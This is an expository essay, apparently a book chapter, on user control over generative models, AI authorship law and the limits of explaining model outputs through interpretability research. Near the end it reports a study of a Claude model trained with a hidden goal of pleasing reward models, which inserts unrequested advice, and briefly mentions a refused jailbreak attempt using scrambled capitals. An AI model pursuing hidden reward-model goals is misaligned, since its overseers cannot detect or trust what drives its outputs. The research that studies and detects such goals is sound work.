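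Image tools have moved in the same direction. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets a user supply a sketch, a depth map or a posed stick figure along with the prompt. She can then choose where the bus driver's arms go by drawing them. Music ControlNet, also from 2023, lets a user supply curves for melody, loudness and rhythm along with a text prompt.

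These controls help because each has a meaning the user already understands and affects a limited part of the result. But someone had to choose them. MIDI-DDSP offers a brightness setting because its designers measured brightness, so a violinist who thinks about bow pressure has to translate that into brightness. McPherson and colleagues object that designers forget that somebody chose these descriptions, and their objection applies here too.

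For the bus driver story, the user can work at an intermediate level by asking for an outline, replacing the letters with a passport, and then having the model write the scenes. An outline is less reliable than the vibrato setting because a synthesizer computes its sound from the numbers it gets, whereas a language model processes the outline as more text and may depart from it.

### How much control makes an author

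In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. US copyright protects only a human's expression of an idea, not the idea itself. The Office regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which the system then turns into expression.

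One of the U.S. Copyright Office's examples is a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe and glasses, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The picture shows all of this, but the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, coloring or pose, or the human hand that holds the newspaper. The Office also notes that the same prompt can yield many different pictures. In its view, repeatedly revising the prompt doesn't give the user more control, because it amounts to rolling the dice again.

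The Office distinguishes prompting from the work of Jackson Pollock, which some people had compared it to because he couldn't foresee every splash of paint either. It says Pollock chose the colors, the number of layers and where each addition went, and carried out those choices with his own body. It accepts that users can own their own drawings that remain visible in the output, or their creative arrangement of generated material. Tools that let users change a selected region of a picture may also give them enough control for ownership, depending on the case.

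The dice comparison is fair for someone who submits the same prompt fifty times. It fits less well for someone who revises the prompt to fix what is wrong with each result, because her changes make some outcomes more likely than others, which nobody can do with fair dice. But she still doesn't determine the details, and the Office considers that decisive.

The leading test case concerns Jason Allen, whose picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen made it with the image generator Midjourney, and told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times before editing the result in Photoshop and enlarging it with another program. The Office asked him to give up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and refused to register the picture when he declined. Its review board upheld the refusal in September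 2023. Allen sued a year later in federal court in Colorado (*Allen v. Perlmutter*), and the court had not ruled by the end of 2025.

The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in November 2023. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers, to make a portrait of a young woman, which he posted online. A blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem, without permission and without Li's watermark. The court held that the picture was a protected work and that Li was its author, and it ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

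The court reasoned that Li had shown aesthetic judgment by choosing the prompts and their order, setting the technical parameters, and adjusting both after seeing the first result until he had a picture he liked. The parameters included the seed, which many commercial services don't let users set. With a fixed seed, the composition often survives small changes to the prompt, so Li could make more targeted corrections than a user who gets a new seed every time. The Beijing court and the Copyright Office both accept that the user makes some choices and the model fills in the rest. They disagree because they apply different tests, not because of the seed. The court asked whether the user's choices showed enough of his own judgment, while the Copyright Office asks who determined the expressive details.

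### Gardeners and clients

In *Growing the Image*, Nick Young and Enrico Terrone compare making images with Midjourney to gardening. They argue that Midjourney is an artistic medium, as living plants are for a gardener. In their view, it isn't an artist or co-author because it has no intentions, and it isn't an ordinary tool because it is too unpredictable and gives its user too little control. A gardener decides what to plant and where, and later what to cut back. People still regard the garden as the gardener's work, even though the shape of each leaf comes from the plant.

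The comparison with gardening fits an afternoon of prompting and selecting quite well, and it explains how someone can be responsible for a whole without having planned its parts. It fits a single short prompt less well, just as scattering a packet of wildflower seeds hardly amounts to designing a garden. Another difference is that the way Midjourney paints a face comes from pictures other people made, whereas no other gardener shaped the leaves of an oak.

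In *Diffusing the Creator* (2023), Donal Khosrowi, Finola Finn and Elinor Clark argue that the creator of an AI-generated work is, in the first instance, a collective that can include the user, the system, its developers and the people whose work served as training data. The strength of each one's claim depends on what they contributed. Emanuele Arielli also treats such works as shared creations. On this view, Allen can share credit for his picture rather than being its sole author or not an author at all. His 624 rounds give him a stronger claim than a single prompt would, and the painters Midjourney learned from have a claim too. A copyright office would find this view hard to apply because someone has to own the rights, but it seems to describe where the picture came from more accurately than either alternative.

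A common objection to concerns about control is that people have always commissioned illustrators, and a client controls no more of the picture than someone who writes a prompt. If the client sends a paragraph about a bus driver and a suitcase, the illustrator chooses the face, the light and the lining of the case, and the client can't predict these details either. Both the client and the user of an image model can ask for changes, but the user will usually get them faster.

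The comparison between prompting a model and commissioning an illustrator is largely right about the amount of control, so a gap between instruction and result is nothing new. It doesn't help the user's claim to authorship, though, because the author of a commissioned picture is normally the illustrator, not the client. The Copyright Office has used this comparison to explain why prompts aren't enough for authorship. The Beijing court considered it too and reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that an illustrator has a will of her own and a model doesn't, so only the person using the model can be creating the picture.

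The client can also control the picture in ways other than adding detail to her instructions. She can choose an illustrator whose earlier work she likes, much as the retoucher draws on experience with one model. The illustrator can also ask, before drawing anything, whether the driver should look frightened or curious. A user could have a chatbot ask her similar questions, and she would then make more of the choices herself. But the chatbot would ask only about details it recognized as open, so it might never ask about the peaked cap.

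## Why a complete record of the computation is not an explanation

The company running the model that wrote the bus driver story can get every number the model computed, either by storing them or by repeating the run exactly. It may still be unable to tell a reader why the model put letters in the suitcase.

### The length of the record

A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per weight for each token, because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, so one token takes about 250 million operations. Someone who checked one operation a second, day and night, would need about 8 years. Mistral Large 4, a current model from the French company Mistral, uses only some of its weights for any given token, but those number 49 billion. One token therefore takes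 about 98 billion operations, which would take about 3,100 years to check. At that rate, checking the 1,330 tokens of the story would take about four million years.

This is what Humphreys means by essential opacity, and it arose long before language models became impressive. In an eight-hour day, the same person could check one token from a model with 14,400 weights. She could not realistically finish checking a token from GPT-2 small, which is more than 8,000 times larger, or from Mistral Large 4, which would take her about 400 times as long as GPT-2 small.

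Dividing the work among many people doesn't help much. In three days and nights, a thousand people could work through the calculations GPT-2 does for one token, but each of them would know only a thousandth of those calculations. Together they would only have confirmed what was already known, that the computer multiplies correctly.

People can still explain some of what a model does even when it is far too large to check by hand. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found the parts of GPT-2 small responsible for identifying a sentence's indirect object, such as "Mary" in "John gave Mary a drink". The researchers did this without reading the record line by line.

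### Why a short explanation must be wrong somewhere

An explanation that people can use has to be much shorter than the record. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that this has a price. Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a second function *g* that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to understand. The measure of simplicity is again the length of the shortest program, the Kolmogorov complexity *K*. For some constant *c*,

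$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x.$$

If *g* gave the right output for every input, *f* and *g* would be the same function. The short program for *g* would then compute *f* as well, so *f* couldn't need a longer one.

Suppose the support model weighs dozens of considerations, and an engineer sums them up as "it escalates every refund over $200". If the model's behavior is more complex than that, her summary must be wrong about at least one possible complaint. It could be wrong about half of them, or only about one that nobody will ever send. The theorem doesn't determine how many, so she has to test the summary on real complaints.

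The number of weights in a network doesn't determine how complex its function is. A network with a billion weights that has only learned to tell odd numbers from even ones computes a function that a one-line rule describes perfectly. A language model's function probably needs a longer description, but nobody can calculate how much longer, because Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description, is uncomputable in general.

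Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. Whether this holds depends on how the regulator measures error. A regulator who requires the explanation to be right for every possible input may well be asking for the impossible. But a short rule can have a tiny average error on the inputs that come up, even when the model is complicated.

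In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the stronger claim that some AI decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His claim is mainly about superintelligent systems that work in new and unrestricted domains, and he grants that people can explain simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

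Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that approves or rejects a mortgage application based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts, together with the network's weights, would be accurate but useless. Naming only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but Yampolskiy considers it inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

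He supports this with an argument about data compression. An explanation that is shorter than the model but keeps everything relevant to the decision would be a lossless compressed copy. Some strings of digits can't be compressed, but that doesn't show that the decisions of any actual model can't be. Models often repeat themselves, for example by comparing time to a river again and again, so they don't behave much like random strings.

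The mortgage example also assumes that an accurate explanation has to mention every contributing factor. Suppose the applicant has missed two payments, and the network would have rejected her for that whatever the other facts were. Then "you missed two payments" is a short and completely accurate account of what was enough for the rejection.

### The search for the smallest explanation

Computer scientists call a set of facts like the missed payments a sufficient reason. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define it for a model *f* that makes yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no inputs. Given an applicant *x*, a set *S* of her facts is sufficient if

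$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \text{ for every } z.$$

Here the facts in *S* keep her values, and all the others can take any values *z*. People usually find smaller sets more useful. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging how interpretable a type of model is by how hard it is to compute such explanations.

"Hard" describes how the work grows with the size of the problem. Twenty facts form about a million possible sets, and a computer can try them all, but a hundred facts form about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. A problem is hard in this sense if the work grows this rapidly for every known method in at least some cases.

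For neural networks, it is hard to confirm that even one proposed set is sufficient, because ruling out every counterexample may mean trying an astronomical number of combinations. Finding the smallest sufficient set for one applicant is even harder. As far as anyone knows, it would stay hard even if any set could be checked instantly, because there would still be too many sets to check.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for neural networks, finding one set for all applicants is easier than finding one for a single applicant, although both are hard. A single applicant can have a vast number of different minimal sets. For all applicants together there is exactly one, and it contains every fact that can change the decision for some applicant. A program can therefore discard facts one at a time without removing any that belong in the set. But the result may not explain much, because if each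 of the hundred facts changes the decision for some applicant, the set contains all hundred.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study similar questions about what happens inside a model, rather than the facts that go into it. They examine how hard it is to find circuits, small groups of neurons (the network's basic computing units) that reproduce its output when all the other neurons are switched off. Finding a circuit below a given size that works for one input is NP-complete, the same difficulty that Yu and colleagues established for finding a prompt. Finding one that works for all inputs is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues also show that quick methods can't be relied on to find a circuit close in size to the smallest one.

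Barceló and colleagues had already found that sufficient reasons are hard to compute, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is true even for a network with a single hidden layer between input and output.

These results concern the worst case, and a network trained on real data may be easier to analyze than the networks in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence is against it. They also point out that programs for solving logic puzzles often work well on NP-complete problems in practice, and might solve some of these problems too.

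Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for a more modest task, which is to find a circuit that works for one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The full network gives the right output and a network with every neuron switched off doesn't, so if a program switches neurons off in a fixed order, the output must become wrong at some point. The program can find such a point among a million neurons in about twenty checks by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

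Even the smallest circuit may not be the only good explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. Its six parts feed into a final step that gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the network's output always equals *x*₂. One part copies *x*₂, so that part alone is a complete circuit. In another circuit, one part mixes *x*₁ into *x*₂ and a second cancels *x*₁ out again. This circuit also works for every input, and neither part can be removed. Someone who found only this circuit would give a correct but roundabout account of the network, because the part that copies *x*₂ is enough to explain the output.

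Hadad and colleagues also developed a way to prove that a circuit matches the full network over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits checked only on samples could stop matching the network when the input changed slightly. The proofs used standard image networks from verification research, which are very different from large language models.

### One case and one alternative

The refund customer wants to know why her case went to a supervisor instead of being paid at once. An answer has to explain why her complaint led to the first outcome rather than the second, and it can leave out nearly everything else the model computed.

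Questions like hers can be much easier to answer. Bassan and colleagues call a set of facts a contrastive reason if changing them can change the decision. They prove that a single fact is necessary to a decision exactly when changing that fact alone would reverse it. For yes-or-no facts, checking this takes one more run of the model. An engineer could change "$240" to "$90" in the complaint, keep the seed, and see whether the case still goes to a supervisor. Words and amounts have more than two possible values, so each alternative needs its own run, but a run takes seconds.

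Rao proves that an explanation for cases close to one applicant's can be at least as accurate as an equally complex explanation of the whole model, because any explanation of the whole model also covers that applicant's case. This doesn't conflict with the finding that the smallest sufficient reason can be harder to compute for one applicant than for all of them, since a short explanation can exist and still be hard to find.

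The answer can depend on which alternative the customer has in mind. In the toy support desk, at temperature 1.0, the random number 0.70 selected "escalate the case". If she asks why the model escalated instead of looking up the order, the answer is the draw, since any number below 0.637 would have led to a lookup. If she asks why escalation had a 20 percent chance instead of 2 percent, the draw is irrelevant, and the answer has to come from her complaint and the weights. Both answers are true, but a customer who got only the first might reasonably feel that the company had avoided her question.

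An accurate answer about one case can also mislead people about the next. Adolfi and colleagues connect their results to "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on the test examples but not elsewhere. This may not matter to the customer, who has only one refund, but it matters to the engineer who has to stop the model from escalating harmless cases. The worst-case results and Rao's theorem are more important for her. The story is also hard to explain because a reader could ask thousands of questions about its 1,330 tokens besides "Why letters instead of money?", and nobody can answer them all in advance.

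### What happens when models grow

In the best-known early test on a large model, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, gets from the right answer on a multiple-choice exam to the letter that labels it. In this 2023 study, they measured how far each component raised the score of the right letter compared with the average for A, B, C and D. By using this contrast, they deliberately left out how the model knew to reply with a letter at all.

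Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) and one further block, which makes 5,200 components. Just 45 of these components accounted for 80 percent of the total direct effect in favour of the right letter on 128 multiple-choice questions. Some of the heads attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output. The researchers then inserted the outputs of components on one question into a run on another, to check that the components influenced the answer.

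It was less clear what these heads respond to. The researchers suspected something like "the third item in a list", which worked fairly well for the usual labels A to D but explained only part of what the heads did when the labels were random letters. They also found that the two components with the largest direct effect had a much smaller effect overall, which they could not satisfactorily explain. The study did not examine how the model knew which answer was right.

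So the methods worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, at least for one narrow skill. A smaller model would not have been a substitute, because the version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights picked the right letter only 26 percent of the time, which is about chance, while the large version did so 68 percent of the time. Researchers have since developed more detailed methods, including attribution graphs, but the study is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a model with tens of billions of weights can't be analyzed this way.

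Larger models might be easier to understand, since they have room to give each concept its own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image-recognition models with 6.8 to 89 million weights. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a given unit in a network and nine that hardly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate the unit more. People who could answer correctly had presumably understood something about what the unit detects.

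More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the models differed little. Having more weights or more training images did not make a model easier to interpret. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest of the nine, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. The 80 percent figure also overstates how interpretable the models are, because Zimmermann and colleagues used the most extreme images for the main test, and scores fell sharply when they chose less extreme ones.

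These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment looked at single units, while later work on features often doesn't. Still, the experiment gives little support to the hope that models become easier to understand as they grow, and not much more to the fear that growth itself makes them harder to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people who want interpretable models will have to design them to be interpretable.

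In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuits they could find for a set of simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. Switching off a circuit's few neurons severely damaged performance on the task, even with the rest of the network intact, so the model did depend on them.

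This makes the sparse models less capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes them as keeping "some" ability to model language, which is far less than people expect of a current chatbot. A 16-fold saving on simple tasks also doesn't show that anyone could build a model on the scale of Mistral Large 4 this way at a bearable cost. Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers, so that layers from both could work together in a single run.

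*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines individual weights. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so there may be no short description of what it does. In the sparse models, the researchers could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time. They couldn't do this in the dense models, even Pythia-70m, which has little more than half as many weights as GPT-2 small.

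## Tracing an output through the model's internal features

Gao and colleagues made their sparse models easier to read by training them differently, but the models most people use are dense. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a way to trace single outputs of a dense model without changing it. Researchers train a more readable substitute for part of the model, then use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

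### A substitute made of features

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a block of neurons that processes the information at each position. A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for explaining an output. The usual explanation for this mixing is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

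Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what the blocks of neurons compute. Its units are called features. Training pushes it towards two goals at once, matching the original blocks and keeping most features at zero:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{penalty for active features})$$

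Here $y^{\ell}$ is the real output of the block in layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the substitute's version, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognize, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. "Cross-layer" means a feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains researchers have to follow.

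The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. By the researchers' measure, its reconstruction was still off by 21.7 percent. They also tested a substitute for a smaller research model with 18 layers, using prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The substitute's top choice for the next token matched the model's only half the time, so if it wrote the bus driver story by itself, its text would soon differ from the model's.

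People then have to work out what each feature represents, mostly by reading passages in which it is active. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check their labels, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot exactly when a feature responds. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found numerous mistakes in their own labels. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse in areas less tidy than arithmetic, which include writing a story about a suitcase.

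### From one prompt to a graph

A substitute that matches the model half the time can't explain much, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other), and hold these fixed in the substitute. They also record the difference between what each block computed and what the features reproduced, and add it back as an "error node". With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two produce the output in the same way.

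With attention held fixed, the features' influences on one another simply add up. If $a_s$ is the activity of a source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of its connection to a target feature, the arrow between them has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

and the total input to the target is the sum of all arrows pointing at it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capital cities and −0.5 from an error node. Its input is 4.5, and anyone can see where most of it came from. The final arrows lead to the scores of the likeliest next tokens. The graph can therefore help explain why "letters" had a high score, but the random draw that selected it lies outside.

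Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program prunes the graph by removing the parts that contribute least to the output, usually cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten. Heavier pruning makes the explanation shorter but somewhat less accurate. A completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. In one case, where the model completed an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and harsher pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

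The researchers then group nodes by hand. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "digital" in different forms and contexts, but the researchers group them together because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but none of their methods produced all the groupings they needed.

The graph describes the substitute, so to test whether the original model works the same way, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features while the original runs and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. They usually push the features well beyond their normal range, for instance by reversing their sign. Some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how the researchers make the change, so Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence.

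### A capital in two steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model could do the same within a single forward pass, or it could have learned a direct link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" from its training text.

The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the other, the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly.

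When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened too, but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence to find the features that stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

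The last test is persuasive because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". If the direct route alone had determined the answer, replacing Texas with California should have made little difference. The researchers could also substitute places that weren't US states, but some of these required a much stronger intervention, which suggests that such features fit slightly less naturally into the same circuit.

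### The rhyme before the line

Dong and colleagues' probes could forecast features of a reply, but the experiment did not show whether the models used the information the probes read. Lindsey and colleagues tested this for rhymes. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. They took the most likely token at each step, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

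The researchers traced the circuit back from "rabbit", the last word of the second line, and found that important parts of it were active at the line break, before the model had begun that line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for the candidates "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to look for a word that both rhymed and made sense.

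When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", which no longer rhymed. They repeated this on 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change had an effect only at the line break token.

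The planned word also influenced the words before it. The graph for "like" contains the same "rabbit" features, which here promote words that introduce a comparison. Suppressing them led the model to write a different transition that suited "habit". So an explanation of "like" that mentioned only the earlier text would leave out part of the cause, because the model had not yet written "rabbit".

This is much better evidence of planning than a successful probe, because changing the presumed plan changed the line. But it doesn't mean the model plans everything. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the others or the substitute lacked the right features. "Rabbit" also comes just seven words after the line break, while the suitcase might open five hundred words into the story. A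 result about one line of verse doesn't show whether letters were already a candidate when the bus left the depot.

### A reminder to call the police

Tracing can sometimes find a cause that a reader could hardly guess from the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training text described a fictional study of odd preferences in reward models, which are separate programs that score a language model's answers during training. The altered model learned to satisfy these preferences, including some that nobody had trained it to satisfy.

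When asked for top law schools, the model listed five and then advised the user to call 911 if she ever witnessed a crime. The researchers generated 50 continuations from the end of the list. The model mentioned 911 in 42 percent of them and urged the user to vote in 56 percent. The graph linked the change of subject partly to features representing the reward model's preferences. The main feature was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but on only one of the same questions when they appeared without the conversational format. After the researchers suppressed all of these features, the model mentioned 911 in only 6 percent of continuations and never urged the user to vote.

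The user's question about law schools did not specify any of this, so rereading it would not have shown her the reason for the output. The researchers, however, already knew that the model had a hidden goal and what that goal was about, which made it far easier to recognize a relevant feature among millions. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important problems, and that finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

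### Where the graphs go blank

The researchers selected the examples above from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what happened inside the model.

Sometimes error nodes hide almost all of the path from input to output. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that refused a request for password-stealing software. The request used scrambled capital letters to try to get past the model's safeguards. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, because the substitute model had learned from ordinary text and reproduced such strange input badly. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so tracing stops there and can't show what in the request triggered the refusal.

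Frozen attention causes another kind of failure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The original graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the new one. The arrow is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word and not to "visiting". The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of activity on option B, but not how the model selected that option.

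A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model answers. With the made-up name Michael Batkin, they stay active and the model declines. An explanation of why the model answered a question about Jordan therefore has to include inactive features, which the researchers found only by comparing the two prompts. The question "Why letters instead of money?" may be similar. If something in the text suppressed the features for money, a graph of the features that were active when the model wrote "letters" would not show that suppression.

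Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Different features promoted "during" in different contexts, and larger substitutes split the word among more specific features. This makes it hard to apply a finding from one prompt to another, since the same mechanism may involve different features in each.

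The tests can confirm the broad outline of a graph but not its details, because they typically change whole groups of features and use the range of layers where the effect is largest. In a more demanding comparison, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar in direction (about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

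### The hours in a thousand words

Lindsey and colleagues say that when a graph works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting all the follow-up tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, estimates that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

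Each graph explains one token, and the bus driver story has 1,330. Reading all the graphs would take 1,330 to 2,660 hours at one to two hours each. At three hours each, it would take 3,990 hours, or about two years of full-time work. That is a lot for one short story, though far less than the four million years someone would need to check a large model's arithmetic by hand. If the success rate stayed at a quarter, about 1,000 of the tokens would still lack a satisfying graph after those two years.

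The estimate is probably too low for tokens late in the story. By then the model is processing more than a thousand tokens instead of a few dozen, and graphs grow with the length of the text. Each token also depends on earlier ones. Suppose the graph for "letters" leads back to the word "envelope" two sentences earlier. The model wrote that word too, so explaining it takes another graph, which may lead to a third word. If each graph has a one in four chance of success, independently of the others, a chain of three has a one in 64 chance.

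In another way, the estimate is far too high, because nobody needs all 1,330 graphs. A reader who asks about the letters doesn't care why the model put "the" before "suitcase", and a handful of well-chosen graphs might satisfy her. The refund customer needs even fewer, since only a few tokens determine whether her case goes to a supervisor. Tracing a long output completely would take too many hours, but tracing an important decision that depends on one or two tokens could well be worth a day of someone's time, if that person has access to the model's weights and a substitute trained for that model.

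It may also be possible to trace the links between tokens without looking at features. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses the term "attribution graph" for a different diagram, whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the output. An existing method estimates how much each output token depended on every earlier token, as shares that add up to one. Multiplying the shares along a path links an output token back to the prompt. If half the score for "letters" comes from "envelope", and 40 percent of the score for "envelope" comes from "locked", this path assigns 20 percent of "letters" to "locked". Such a graph can cover a long answer and show which words in the prompt mattered, but it doesn't show what the model did with them.

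### Following attention, and sharing the work

Within four months, Anthropic had an answer to the problem of frozen attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying the numbers at one with the numbers at the other. If features describe both positions, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each side:

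$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} (\text{feature } i \text{ here}) \cdot W \cdot (\text{feature } j \text{ there}),$$

where *W* comes from the head's weights. Researchers can sort the pairs by size and read off what drew the model's attention to a word.

In the Aunt Sally example, this reveals two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match features for a first name with features for a title in front of a name, and so mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular, so they attend to the marked word. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the mark in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts.

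In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to features for a correct answer, which are active on "1945". The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to one of the wrong options. Lieberum and colleagues had found heads in Chinchilla that copied the letter of the right answer, but had not determined how the model picked out that answer. Kamath and colleagues trace the process one step further back, to the features that the heads respond to.

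Their method is also incomplete. Positions compete for attention, so a full explanation would have to cover why the model ignored the other words, and the researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. They also had to change more heads than they expected, between 3 and 10 percent of those in the model. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, another in a later layer compensates. When they held the remaining heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes. This kind of backup makes tracing harder in general, because switching off a part that helped produce an output may not change that output.

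Other people can now try the method on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, in May 2025, along with a website where anyone can generate a graph for their own prompt. The first models studied with the library, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, have about two billion and one billion weights. Users can also test a graph by setting features to any value and watching the output change. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes an independent attempt by the interpretability company Goodfire, which trained its own substitute with 589,824 features for a 12-layer model.

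Automation could reduce the hours of work, and labelling and grouping nodes is an obvious place to start. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a program that analyses the graphs of Gemma-2-2b using additional prompts that keep a concept but vary its context. Its developers have medium confidence in it for short factual prompts and low confidence for long reasoning or larger models. When they described it, they had not yet tested its results by changing features in the model, and without that test the program mainly produces hypotheses faster.

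### Several circuits for one behaviour

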